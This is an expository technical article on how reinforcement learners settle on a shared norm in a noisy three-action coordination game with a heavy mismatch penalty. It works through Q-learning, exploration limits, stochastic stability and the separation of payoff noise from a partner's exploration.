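# Learning a shared norm in noisy coordination games with heavy mismatch penalties

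## The game, the learners and what counts as a norm

Agents that learn by trial and error, such as robots or trading programs, often have to settle on a common way of acting without being told which one. Researchers in multi-agent learning study this problem with small games that the agents play repeatedly. In each round, an agent picks an action and receives a payoff that depends partly on its partner's choice. The payoff makes the agent slightly more or less likely to pick that action again. A group that learns this way can settle on a way of acting that works tolerably and stick with it, even though another would have given everyone a higher payoff.

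Two agents each choose one of three actions, a, b or c. They cannot talk, and neither sees what the other chose. If both choose a or both choose c, each earns 10 on average. If both choose b, each earns 7. If one chooses a and the other c, each loses 30, and every other combination yields 0 on average. The agents would do best by matching on a or c, but if they guess wrong about which, they lose far more than they would give up by choosing b, and simple learners tend to end at b. Each outcome also yields one of two amounts at random, so an agent with a disappointing payoff cannot tell whether it was unlucky or its partner was trying a different action.

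### The three-action game

This game comes from Yang, Meng and colleagues, in *Accelerating Norm Emergence*, a 2016 conference paper, where it bears the name "fully stochastic coordination game with high penalty". A coordination game is a game in which agents do well by making their actions fit together. The payoffs are these:

| Outcome | Two possible payoffs, probability 1/2 each | Average | Distance of each payoff from the average |
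|---|---|---|---|
| both play a, or both play c | 8 or 12 | 10 | 2 |
| both play b | 0 or 14 | 7 | 7 |
| one plays a, the other c | −20 or −40 | −30 | 10 |
| exactly one plays b | −5 or 5 | 0 | 5 |

According to the paper's text, the two numbers in a cell of the six-action game are amounts that the agents receive with probability 0.5 each. The heading of the original table could suggest instead that they are the payoffs of agent 1 and agent 2. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the same work, adds that the expected payoffs equal those of the game without noise. Neither version specifies whether both agents get the same draw or separate ones, but this does not affect the average payoffs or the odds that a single agent faces.

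Putting the average in place of each random payoff gives the noise-free version:

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays a** | 10 | 0 | −30 |
| **Agent plays b** | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent plays c** | −30 | 0 | 10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Both agents playing a is an equilibrium because an agent that switches to b drops from 10 to 0, and one that switches to c drops to −30. Both playing c is an equilibrium for the same reason. Both playing b is also an equilibrium, since either switch takes an agent from 7 to 0. No other cell of the table is an equilibrium. For instance, if one agent plays a and the other plays b, the first gains 7 by switching to b.

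A norm is an equilibrium that every agent in a group follows. Yang and colleagues use a common definition that also requires several *equivalent* equilibria to exist. Their own game does not meet this condition, because its three equilibria do not all have the same value, so the condition is best dropped. The two best norms are everyone playing a and everyone playing c. The safe norm is everyone playing b. Its payoff is 3 lower per round, but an agent that follows it and meets a partner who fails to match gets 0 on average and never incurs the mismatch penalty of 30. In this three-action game, a norm always means the same action for everyone, but in other games it can mean different actions. For example, when two drivers reach a junction from neighbouring roads, one needs to wait while the other goes, and the norm "yield to the left" determines who waits.

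The largest single payoff in the game, 14, belongs to the safe norm, while the best norms never pay more than 12. A learner starts without the payoff table, but an agent that knew it could often work out its partner's action from its own payoff. If that agent played a, a payoff of 8 or 12 would mean that its partner played a, −5 or 5 would mean b, and −20 or −40 would mean c.

### How the agents learn

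Most of these studies use a stripped-down form of Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a Q-value for each action, which is its running estimate of what the action is worth. After it plays an action and receives a payoff r, it moves the estimate for that action part of the way towards r:

Q ← Q + α (r − Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose an agent values action a at 4 and uses α = 0.1. It plays a, its partner plays c, and it receives a payoff of −40. The new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × (−40 − 4) = −0.4. The agent then needs six payoffs of 10 in a row to bring the estimate back above 4. *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?* (Sullivan, Panait and colleagues, 2005) applies its "learning rate" to the old estimate, so the 0.95 in its experiments corresponds to α = 0.05 here.

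An agent that always took its best-rated action might never discover a better one, so learners also explore by deliberately trying other actions. The exploration rate, ε, is the probability that an agent picks its action at random instead of taking the best-rated one. With three actions and ε = 0.3, a random pick lands on the best-rated action a third of the time, so the agent plays that action with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The 2018 paper splits ε among the other actions only, which would give 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, so the same ε can mean different amounts of exploration in different papers.

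Boltzmann exploration, another common scheme, picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T) instead of exploring at a fixed rate. T is a "temperature" that the designer lowers over time. With Q-values of 10, 7 and 0, a temperature of 5 gives probabilities of about 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. At a temperature of 1, the first action's probability rises to about 0.95.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguishes independent learners from joint-action learners by what they observe, and the field still uses this distinction. An independent learner observes only its own actions and payoffs, and keeps one Q-value per action, three in this game. A joint-action learner also observes its partner's actions. It keeps a Q-value for every pair of actions, nine in this game, and counts how often the partner has chosen each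 action. It then values each of its own actions by averaging the Q-values of the pairs that include it, weighted by how often the partner has chosen the other action in the pair.

Suppose a joint-action learner has learned the average payoffs correctly and has seen its partner play a twice, b seven times and c once. It values a at 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = −1, b at 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, and c at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.1 × 10 = −5. It therefore plays b, even though it has learned that the payoff is 10 when both play a. An independent learner whose partner played each action equally often would reach roughly the same values by averaging its own payoffs, which is why Claus and Boutilier found that the extra information helped joint-action learners little.

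Independent learners need less memory than joint-action learners, and they suit settings where agents cannot observe each other. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat compare the storage each kind needs in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, a 2012 survey written with robotics in mind. With seven agents and six actions each, independent learners need 42 Q-values in total for each state of the environment, while joint-action learning needs 6⁷, or 279,936.

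For a single agent in an unchanging environment, Q-values converge to the true values of the actions, provided that α shrinks slowly and the agent keeps trying every action. In a coordination game, an action's value depends on what the partner does, so it shifts when the partner's behaviour changes: c is worth 10 against a partner who plays c and −30 against one who plays a. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem only while the other agents keep their behaviour fixed, and not once they are learning too.

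### Where the game comes from

The three-action game descends from two games in Claus and Boutilier's paper, the climbing game and the penalty game. In both, the two agents share one payoff. Rows give the first agent's action and columns the second's:

| | Climbing: a | Climbing: b | Climbing: c | Penalty: a | Penalty: b | Penalty: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 | 10 | 0 | k |
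| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 | k | 0 | 10 |

In the penalty game, the experimenter sets the penalty k to zero or less. Claus and Boutilier judged that at k = −100 learners were virtually certain to end at b, with its payoff of 2, and the chance of reaching a payoff of 10 rose as k approached zero. Setting k to −30 and raising the payoff of 2 to 7 gives the noise-free version of the three-action game.

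The climbing game has a single best equilibrium, which pays 11, and a lesser one, which pays 7. Both agents playing c is not an equilibrium, since the first agent can raise the payoff from 5 to 6 by switching to b. In Claus and Boutilier's runs, both learners began at c, then one switched to b for a payoff of 6, the other followed for 7, and they stayed there. The paper also gives a theorem, with an informal argument, that both kinds of learner will almost surely reach an equilibrium if learning rates shrink suitably and exploration fades while every action still gets tried, but the theorem does not establish which equilibrium they will reach.

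Noise came next. Sullivan's team and Matignon's both credit two noisy versions of the climbing game to Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. A slash separates two payoffs with probability 1/2 each:

| | Partially stochastic: a | Partially stochastic: b | Partially stochastic: c | Fully stochastic: a | Fully stochastic: b | Fully stochastic: c |
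|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 | 10/12 | 5/−65 | 8/−8 |
| **b** | −30 | 14/0 | 6 | 5/−65 | 14/0 | 12/0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5/−5 | 5/−5 | 10/0 |

Every average here equals the corresponding entry of the plain climbing game. The 14/0 cell passed unchanged into the three-action game.

The matrices differ between papers, so they are worth checking before comparing results. The fully stochastic table above follows Sullivan and colleagues. In the version that Matignon and colleagues print, the bottom row is 8/−8, 12/0, 10/0, so c against b averages 6, compared with 0 in the plain climbing game. The equilibria stay at 11 and 7, but c becomes a better choice for the first agent when the second plays b, so results on the two versions are not strictly comparable. *QSIM* (2026), which tests a newer learning method on the climbing game, reverses the order of the rows and swaps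 the two agents. This moves the best outcome to the bottom left corner but does not change the game itself. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) also includes both the climbing and the penalty game among its test problems.

The games in this section are called "stochastic" only because their payoffs are random. The word causes confusion because in most of game theory a stochastic game, or Markov game, has several states, and the agents' actions affect which state comes next. The games here have one state and never change.

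### From pairs to populations

Early researchers on the climbing game studied whether a fixed pair of agents with a shared payoff would find the best outcome. Other researchers studied whether everyone in a population would come to do the same thing. In 2007, Sen and Airiau proposed a model in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* in which each agent learns from games against many different members of its society. They mainly studied cases where several combinations of actions give the same best payoff, so any norm was as good as another and success meant that the population agreed on one.

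Agreement matters in the three-action game too. If half of a large population plays a, the other half plays c, and partners meet at random, the average payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10. Every agent plays an action that belongs to a best norm, but they would all be better off playing b.

Researchers combined the two lines of work in stages. According to *Accelerating Norm Emergence*, Hao and Leung extended cooperative games with both independent and joint-action learners to populations in 2013, and Hao and other colleagues addressed heavy mismatch penalties together with random payoffs in 2015. The 2016 paper then gave the plainest statement of the combined problem, in which the penalty pushes agents towards the lesser equilibrium while they must also distinguish randomness in the payoffs from the exploration of other learners. Sullivan and colleagues had already described the second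 difficulty for pairs.

In the 2016 setting, every agent meets one randomly chosen neighbour per round and sees only its own action and payoff, though Yang and colleagues also add supervisors that collect reports and send back advice. They use the three-action game as an illustration and run their main comparisons on the six-action version, which has four best norms and two safe ones. In that version, an agent that has given up on b has four good actions to choose from. If its partner has settled on one of them, the agent loses 30 on average by choosing any of the other three.

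## Checking whether a game will pull learners to the worse norm

A designer who knows a game's average payoffs can estimate, before running any learner, whether the game will pull learners to the safe norm. The designer can calculate what each action earns against a partner who picks at random, how much exploration a best norm can survive, and how many members of a large population must err before the others abandon a norm. These calculations use only average payoffs, so randomness around the averages does not change the results, though it makes the averages harder for the agents to learn.

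### A partner who picks at random

At the start of learning an agent has no reason to prefer any action, so its partner faces something close to a uniform partner, one that picks each action with equal probability. In the three-action game, the actions earn the following on average against a uniform partner:

- a earns (10 + 0 − 30) / 3 = −6.67
- b earns (0 + 7 + 0) / 3 = 2.33
- c earns (−30 + 0 + 10) / 3 = −6.67

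Both agents therefore rate b highest at first, by a margin of 9. Each then plays b more often, which makes b an even better choice for the other.

This can happen with a penalty far below 30. If m is the size of the mismatch penalty, a earns an average of (10 − m)/3 against a uniform partner, which is less than b earns once m exceeds 3. In the six-action game of Yang and colleagues, three of the partner's actions trigger the penalty for a, instead of one. There a earns (10 − 3m)/6 and b earns 7/6, so any penalty above 1 is enough.

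This effect is called relative overgeneralization. A learner prefers an action that does tolerably well against many partner actions over one that does better against the right partner action. Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, describe nearly the same thing as "action shadowing". They trace it to the agent keeping a single estimate per action, which mixes the 10 it gets when both play a with the −30 it gets when a meets c. They prove that cooperating Q-learners reach an optimal outcome if each learns its individually best policy, no action shadows the best outcome, and there is only one best outcome. The three-action game fails the last two conditions because it has two best norms and b shadows both.

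Garrido-Merchán analyzes a similar game with three equilibria worth 10, 6 and 4. Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, the actions that lead to them average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so the action that leads to the worst equilibrium looks best. Payoffs for the action that can earn 10 range over 30 points, while those for the cautious action range over only 4, and averaging over an unpredictable partner's choices puts the action with the wider range at a disadvantage.

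More accurate value estimates do not stop learners from settling on the worse norm. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a small grid world in which two agents do best by both standing at position 2, but incur a penalty of 10 if one of them strays to a neighbouring position. Position 4 is a lesser equilibrium that is less sensitive to straying. The risk-neutral learner concentrated on position 4 even when its action values were exact. More elaborate learners also have trouble with mismatch penalties. When *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) added a penalty for failed coordination to a selection task, the success rate of every baseline method dropped substantially.

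A partner who plays every action equally often is only a model of the first rounds. If the partner comes to favour action a strongly enough, a becomes the better choice. In the three-action game, this requires the partner to play a at least about 65% of the time, with the rest split evenly between b and c.

### How much exploration a best norm survives

Suppose the partner has settled on a but still explores at rate ε. With three actions, it plays a with probability 1 − 2ε/3 and each of the others with probability ε/3. The agent's average payoffs are then:

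- for a: 10(1 − 2ε/3) − 30(ε/3) = 10 − 50ε/3
- for b: 7ε/3

Action a earns more than b when 10 > 57ε/3, or when ε is below 10/19 (about 0.53). At ε = 0.3, a earns 5 and b earns 0.7. At ε = 0.6, a earns 0 and b earns 1.4, so an agent that learns correctly will leave the best norm even though its partner rates a highest.

For a penalty of size m, the limit is 30/(27 + m). It reaches 1 at m = 3, as expected, because a partner with ε = 1 chooses uniformly at random. The safe norm, b, has no such limit. If the partner has settled on b, b earns 7 − 14ε/3 and a earns −20ε/3, so b is ahead at every exploration rate.

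The same calculation for the six-action game gives 10 − 70ε/3 for a and 7ε/6 for b, so the limit is 20/49, or about 0.41. Yang and colleagues started their learners at an exploration rate of 0.93, well above this limit, and the two older methods in their comparison settled on a worse norm. Their own method started at the same rate and reached a best norm, so a high starting rate does not lead every learning rule to a worse norm. The limits apply to learners that simply average their payoffs.

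In papers that define ε as the probability of playing any action *other* than the best-rated one, the limits are 0.35 for the three-action game and 0.34 for the six-action game.

Agents that have reached a best norm stay there if exploration is below the limit, but staying below the limit does not ensure that they reach one. If exploration starts at 0.9 and falls slowly, the agents spend the early rounds learning that b is best. By the time ε drops below 0.53, both are likely to be playing b, and playing a is not the better reply to b at any exploration rate. Choosing an exploration schedule that avoids this is a separate problem.

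Leaving a margin is also wise, because the limit comes from comparing long-run averages, while a learner's estimate fluctuates. At ε = 0.3, an agent's estimate for a stays around 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one average payoff of −30 lowers it from 5 to 1.5, and a second in a row lowers it to −1.65, well below b's value of 0.7.

### A large population that makes mistakes

A population can lose a norm if enough members err at the same time to change what is best for the rest. Economists have studied this since the early 1990s, mostly in games with two actions, where the main idea is risk dominance. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant norm is the one whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to play either action. Equivalently, it is the norm where a player loses more by deviating alone.

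*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose between "query" and "local". Each receives 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both stay local. An agent that alone abandons the query norm loses 0.05, while one that alone abandons the local norm loses 0.45. Querying is therefore worthwhile only if the partner queries with a probability above 0.9. This makes the local norm risk-dominant, even though its payoff is lower.

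*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) connected risk dominance to learning. In their models, agents usually choose a best reply, the action that earns most against what they have seen others do, but occasionally err by choosing at random. Young's agents look at a sample of recent play (Ille, 2015, *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*). A few errors don't change the norm, because following it is still the best reply. But once the errors in agents' samples pass a threshold, the other action becomes the best reply and the whole population switches to it.

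A population whose members sometimes make errors never settles permanently on one norm, but it spends more time at norms that take many errors to leave and few to reach. A norm is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the error rate shrinks towards zero. In two-action games with two strict equilibria, the stochastically stable norm is the risk-dominant one.

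If everyone in the three-action game starts at a and a share x of the population errs to c, then a earns 10(1 − x) − 30x = 10 − 40x, b earns 0, and c earns −30 + 40x. At x = 1/4, a earns 0 and c earns −20. Just above this share, b becomes the best reply, and the population moves to b.

If everyone starts at b and a share x errs to a, then playing a earns 10x and playing b earns 7(1 − x). The two are equal at x = 7/17, or about 0.41. Spreading the errors over both a and c would make escape harder, because a would then suffer mismatches with c. Dislodging the safe norm therefore takes errors by 41% of the population, compared with a quarter for a best norm, so in the long run the population ends up at b.

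*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...* (Ellison, 2000) turned this kind of reasoning into a general test. The radius of a norm is the smallest number of errors that can take the population away from it. The coradius is the smallest number of errors that can bring the population to it from the least favourable starting point. If the radius exceeds the coradius, the norm is the only stochastically stable one. Measured as shares of the population, b has a radius of 7/17 and a coradius of 1/4, so b is the only stochastically stable norm.

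With a penalty of size *m*, dislodging *a* through errors to *c* takes a share 10/(10 + *m*) of the population. Dislodging *b* takes 7/17, or about 0.41, whatever the penalty, so *a* is easier to dislodge than *b* when *m* exceeds 100/7, or about 14.3. The table shows how the calculations change with the penalty. The payoff to *b* against a uniform partner is 2.33 in every case.

| Penalty m | a against a uniform partner | Exploration limit for a | Share whose errors dislodge a | Long-run outcome |
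|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.50 | a or c |
| 20 | −3.33 | 0.64 | 0.33 | b |
| 30 | −6.67 | 0.53 | 0.25 | b |
| 100 | −30.00 | 0.24 | 0.09 | b |

For penalties between 3 and 14.3, b is the best reply to a uniform partner, but the long-run outcome is a best norm. Both results can hold because the uniform partner describes the first rounds, while stochastic stability describes play after enough time has passed that the population's starting point no longer matters.

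Random errors can take "incredibly long" to cause a switch, an observation that *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) credits to Ellison in 1993. If 100 agents are at norm a and each errs to c with probability 0.01 per round, the chance that at least 25 err in the same round is about 10⁻²⁷. With ten agents that each err to c with probability 0.1, the chance that at least three err in the same round is about 7%. For a large population with rare errors, the starting point matters much more than which norm is stochastically stable.

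### Why comparing a with b is not enough

The check has to use the whole payoff table, because comparing the norms two at a time does not reveal that the population will end up at b. With only the best norm, a, and the safe norm, b, matching on a pays 10, matching on b pays 7, and a mismatch pays 0. Against a partner who is equally likely to play either, a earns 5 and b earns 3.5. Dislodging a takes 10/17 of the population, while dislodging b takes 7/17. So a beats b on all three measures. Comparing c with b gives the same result, and a and c tie.

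The second best norm, c, causes the harm. An agent at norm a loses 10 when its partner errs to b, but 40 when its partner errs to c, since its payoff falls from 10 to −30. If the designer removed c, the game would no longer pull learners to the worse norm. In *Bandwagon Effects and Long Run Technology Choice* (1998), Kandori and Rob gave conditions under which pairwise comparisons can be trusted. One condition is that the best reply to any mix of actions must be an action in that mix. The three-action game violates this condition because b is the best reply to an even mix of a and c.

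One shortcut that works for some larger games is to look for an action that is the best reply whenever at least half of the others play it. Ellison showed that populations select such "1/2-dominant" equilibria in the long run. The three-action game has none. Action b fails the test because when half the population plays b and the other half a, a earns 5 and b earns 3.5. Action a fails because when half plays a and the other half c, a earns −10 and b earns 0. The designer therefore has to work out the radius and coradius from the whole table.

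### The result depends on how agents err

The long-run calculation gives every error the same weight, so it assumes that an agent at norm a tries c, which lowers its payoff by 40, as readily as an agent at norm b tries a, which lowers its payoff by 7. Bergin and Lipman objected to this in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996), showing that if error rates can differ between states, a suitable choice of rates can make any strict equilibrium the long-run outcome. The reliability of a prediction from stochastic stability therefore depends on its account of why agents err.

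Ille works out when the prediction flips in two-action games. Suppose agents err with probability q at one norm and q^γ at the other, where a larger γ means rarer errors. The share of errors needed to leave the second norm then counts γ times as much. Applying this weighting to the three-action game makes a best norm the long-run outcome if γ/4 exceeds 7/17, or γ is above about 1.65. If agents at b err 5% of the time, agents at a and c would have to err less than about 0.7% of the time. That is quite plausible for agents that avoid experiments with heavy penalties, as Ille assumes they do.

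Log-linear learning is a standard model of such agents. One agent at a time chooses an action with Boltzmann probabilities, based on what each action would earn against the others' current actions. A large class of games has a "potential", a single function that changes by exactly what an agent gains or loses when that agent alone changes its action. In these games, the outcome as the noise vanishes is the one that maximizes the potential.

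In some games, log-linear learning also leads to the safe norm. Garrido-Merchán computes its behaviour in a stag hunt where two agents earn 4 each if both hunt stag, an agent hunting hare always earns 3, and an agent hunting stag alone earns 1. With moderate noise (a temperature of 2), the pair spends 26% of its time at the stag norm and 43% at the hare norm. With little noise (a temperature of 0.1), it spends 99.995% of its time at the hare norm, which is risk-dominant and maximizes the potential.

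In the three-action game, by contrast, log-linear learning favors the best norms. Both agents have the same average payoff in every cell, so that payoff is a potential, and it is highest when both play a or both play c. At a temperature of 1, a pair using log-linear learning spends about 98% of its time at a best norm and 2% at b. At a temperature of 5, it spends about 65% at a best norm and 18% at b. As the noise vanishes, the pair ends up at a best norm however large the penalty is, because a large penalty also makes the damaging errors extremely rare.

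Which account fits depends on how the agent explores. An agent that explores at a fixed rate ε makes mistakes at the same rate however much payoff they lose, so the calculation that favours b applies fairly directly. The long-run case for b is much weaker under Boltzmann exploration, which is closer to log-linear learning. The resemblance is only partial, because a Q-learner's estimates average over past partners instead of using the current partner's action. At a high starting temperature, the Q-learner also chooses actions almost uniformly at random. The early pull towards b affects both kinds of agent.

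A population may also fail to settle on any norm. Ille finds that if agents err often when little is at stake, and neither norm is much harder to dislodge than the other, the population can stay near a mixture of the two. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) reaches a similar result without random errors, using agents that observe a few others and best-reply to what they see. Mixtures are unstable if all agents observe the same number of others, provided that number is more than one. But if some observe few and others many, a mixture with frequent mismatches can be stable. In the three-action game, an agent that judges by its last three partners abandons action *a* after one of them plays *c*, while an agent that judges by its last hundred does so only after more than 25 of them play *c*. A population that combines the two kinds of agent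 should be checked separately.

### What happened when Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty

In the penalty game, where matching on b gives only 2, Claus and Boutilier varied the mismatch payoff k from 0 to −100 and measured how often joint-action learners reached a payoff of 10, averaging over 100 trials. They tested two cooling speeds for Boltzmann exploration, with decay factors of 0.9 and 0.99. Joint-action learners reached 10 less often as the penalty grew, and independent learners followed the same general pattern.

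This fits the calculations. In the penalty game, b overtakes a against a uniform partner once k falls below −8. At k = −100, where learners were almost certain to end at b, a earns −30 against a uniform partner and b earns 0.67. A best norm then survives only up to an exploration rate of about 0.25. The penalty game has a common payoff too, so log-linear learning would favour a best norm in the long run, but this is little reassurance in practice, because real learners with Boltzmann exploration settled at b as their exploration faded, before the long-run result could apply.

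At k = −10 the two actions are nearly level against a uniform partner, with 0 for a and 0.67 for b, and ordinary Boltzmann exploration sometimes ended at 10 and sometimes at 2. Claus and Boutilier used this setting to compare it with three more optimistic ways for joint-action learners to explore:

- **Optimistic** exploration values each action by its best possible outcome. It did badly, because a and c look equally good and the agents have no way to agree on one. Two agents that choose between them at random average 0.
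- **Weighted optimistic** exploration multiplies that best outcome by the estimated chance that the partner will make the matching choice. It reached a best norm every time.
- **Combined** exploration takes the average of an action's best outcome and its ordinary expected value. It also reached a best norm every time, and earned more along the way.

The combined method's success does not carry over to the three-action game. Against a uniform partner with k = −10, the method values a at 5 and b at 1.33, so it correctly starts towards a. In the three-action game it values a at (10 − 6.67)/2 = 1.67 and b at (7 + 2.33)/2 = 4.67, so it starts towards b. It would start towards a only if the best outcome had more than three quarters of the weight. Weighted optimistic exploration ignores the penalty and values a at 3.33 and b at 2.33, so it narrowly favours a. Claus and Boutilier called these experiments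 preliminary and drew few formal conclusions from them.

Claus and Boutilier also noticed that learners have difficulty leaving a norm once they have settled on it, because exploration fades and old evidence accumulates. In the three-action game, a joint-action learner that has seen its partner play *b* 100 times will not rate *a* as the better reply until the partner has played *a* more than 70 times in a row. If the learner counted only the last ten rounds, five would be enough. Limiting the learner's memory in this way showed "considerable practical value" in their initial trials.

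## Telling payoff noise from a partner's exploration

The calculations so far used average payoffs, but a learner sees one payoff at a time. In the three-action game, a bad payoff can come from payoff noise or from a partner that tried a different action. In *Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction between teammates' random actions and randomness in the task itself, and argue that an agent should be able to treat the two differently. They point out that teammates can adapt, which payoff noise can't, so their framework lets an agent be optimistic about teammates.

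### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose an agent has played action x for 1,000 rounds. About half of its payoffs were 10 and half were −30, in no particular order.

In one world, payoffs are fixed, and action x yields 10 if the partner matches it and −30 otherwise. The partner is exploring by tossing a fair coin each round. If the agent keeps playing x, the partner can learn that matching yields 10 and mismatching yields −30. Once the partner's exploration fades, both earn 10 every round, so the agent should persist.

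In the other world, the partner's action doesn't affect the payoff. Action x is a lottery that pays 10 or −30 with equal probability, so the agent should drop it, because it averages −10 however long the agent waits.

Each world produces any given sequence of n payoffs with the same probability, 1/2ⁿ. The payoffs therefore give the agent no evidence about which world it is in, and a longer record or a better statistical method would not change that.

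The learner's best choice then depends on its initial beliefs. Suppose the alternative is a safe norm worth 7 per round, and p is the probability that the partner is the cause. In the long run, persisting earns 10p − 10(1 − p) per round, which exceeds 7 only if p > 0.85.

Matignon and colleagues add another possible cause, a lasting change in the partner's choice. If a partner at norm a tries c once, the agent should ignore it, but if the partner has moved to b for good, the agent should follow.

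### Why averaging and remembering the best both lead to b

Yehoshua and Amato (2020), in *Hybrid Independent Learning in Cooperative Markov Games*, contrast learners that judge an action by its average payoff with learners that judge it by the highest payoff they have seen. In the three-action game, with a uniform partner, both prefer b:

| How the learner values an action | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
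| Average of all payoffs | −6.67 | 2.33 | −6.67 |
| Highest payoff seen | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Average for each partner action, then the best of these | 10 | 7 | 10 |

The partner's exploration misleads the averaging learner. This is relative overgeneralization, and it would happen even in the noise-free version.

Payoff noise misleads the learner that remembers the best payoff. In the noise-free version it would correctly rate a and c at 10 and b at 7. With noise, it wrongly rates b at 14 because of a lucky draw. Yehoshua and Amato describe the same problem in the partially stochastic climbing game, where the highest payoffs are 11 for a, 14 for b and 5 for c.

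Any weighted blend of the two values still ranks b first, because b leads on both. Yehoshua and Amato's rule uses the highest payoff early in the run and the average afterwards, but it still ranks b first here during the early phase.

The calculation in the last row of the table gives the right ranking because it averages over chance but takes the best case over the partner's actions. This requires knowing which payoffs belong to which partner action, and an independent learner doesn't know that. Against a uniform partner, its record for a contains 12, 8, 5, −5, −20 and −40 equally often. The learner could group these into three partner actions with two payoffs each, or treat them as a single lottery over six payoffs.

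### The difficulties that Matignon and colleagues name

Matignon and colleagues divide the coordination problem of independent learners into five difficulties, and add that the list may not be complete. The three-action game has all of them:

| Difficulty | What it means | Case in the three-action game |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-selection | Several best equilibria exist, and mixing them lowers the payoff | One agent picks a, the other picks c, and each loses 30 on average |
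| Non-stationarity | An action's value changes as the partner learns | a is worth 10 while the partner plays a, and 0 after the partner moves to b |
| Stochasticity | The same pair of actions pays different amounts | Both play b twice, and an agent gets 14 and then 0 |
| Alter-exploration | One agent's exploration disturbs what another has learned | Both are at norm a, the partner tries c once, and the agent marks a down |
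| Shadowed equilibria | Straying from one equilibrium can cost more than any straying from another | Straying from a can pay −30, while straying from b never averages below 0 |

An agent can mistake non-stationarity, stochasticity and alter-exploration for one another because each makes the payoff of a single action vary. Telling them apart perfectly would not solve Pareto-selection, because a and c would still tie.

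Alter-exploration increases with group size. If each of n agents explores independently with probability ε, the probability that at least one explores is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.3, this is 0.51 for two agents and 0.97 for ten. An exploration rate that suits a pair can therefore mean that someone explores in almost every round in a larger team.

When b shadows a, a learner may start towards b, but it won't necessarily do so. Under this definition, b shadows a at any mismatch penalty above zero because only the worst deviation counts, but an averaging learner starts towards b only when the penalty exceeds 3.

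### What payoffs alone can achieve

An independent learner loses the guarantees of single-agent learning once its partner learns too. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* gives formal conditions under which the learner's environment stops being Markovian, meaning that an action's next payoff depends on earlier rounds that the learner's current state does not capture.

A learning rule is "completely uncoupled" if it uses only the player's own past actions and payoffs. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no such rule makes play converge with certainty to a pure Nash equilibrium (one without randomized choices) in almost all games that have one. Such rules can reach approximate equilibria.

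The theorem rules out a universal method, but a rule may still succeed in a particular game. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, lists trial-and-error learning and a variant of "regret testing" as well-known rules of this kind. The overview treats payoffs as a fixed function of the players' actions, so the limits it describes come from the other players, even without payoff noise. These results concern reaching some equilibrium, so everyone playing b in the three-action game would count as a success.

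### Information that separates the two sources

A joint-action learner sees its partner's actions, so it can average out payoff noise separately for each pair of actions. After about 24 plays each of (a,a) and (b,b), the difference between their mean payoffs, 10 and 7, is twice its standard error. If both agents pick uniformly at random, this takes about 216 rounds, because each of the nine pairs comes up a ninth of the time.

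Seeing a partner's action requires sensors or messages, and joint-action learners need a larger table. Seeing the action also doesn't determine which norm the players learn. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) reviews fictitious play, in which each player sees the others' actions and best-replies to their past frequencies. When all players share one payoff function, fictitious play converges to an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be the safe norm.

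Agents trained in simulation can be given extra information during training only. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulation's full state to separate the direct effects of a team's actions from changes driven by an opponent or the environment. The opponents in the paper react to the team but follow fixed rules. Opponents that learn at the same time are outside the method's main scope, but the hard part of the three-action game is that the partner is also learning.

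An agent can get some evidence from how its payoffs vary over time, without any additional kind of information, because exploration can fade while payoff noise does not. Suppose the partner rates action *a* highest. The standard deviation of the agent's payoffs for *a* is 12.7 when the partner explores at a rate of 0.3, 4.7 at a rate of 0.03, and 2 when exploration stops. For the lottery *x*, the standard deviation would stay at 20.

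Waiting for exploration to fade takes time, and it has to fade at the right speed. Matignon and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learners on the penalty game with a penalty of 100, starting from a temperature of 5,000 and multiplying it by a constant each round. The learners reached a best outcome in 96.6% of runs with a constant of 0.997, about 73% with 0.998, and none with 0.9. Both agents may also have settled on b by the time they can tell payoff noise from each other's exploration.

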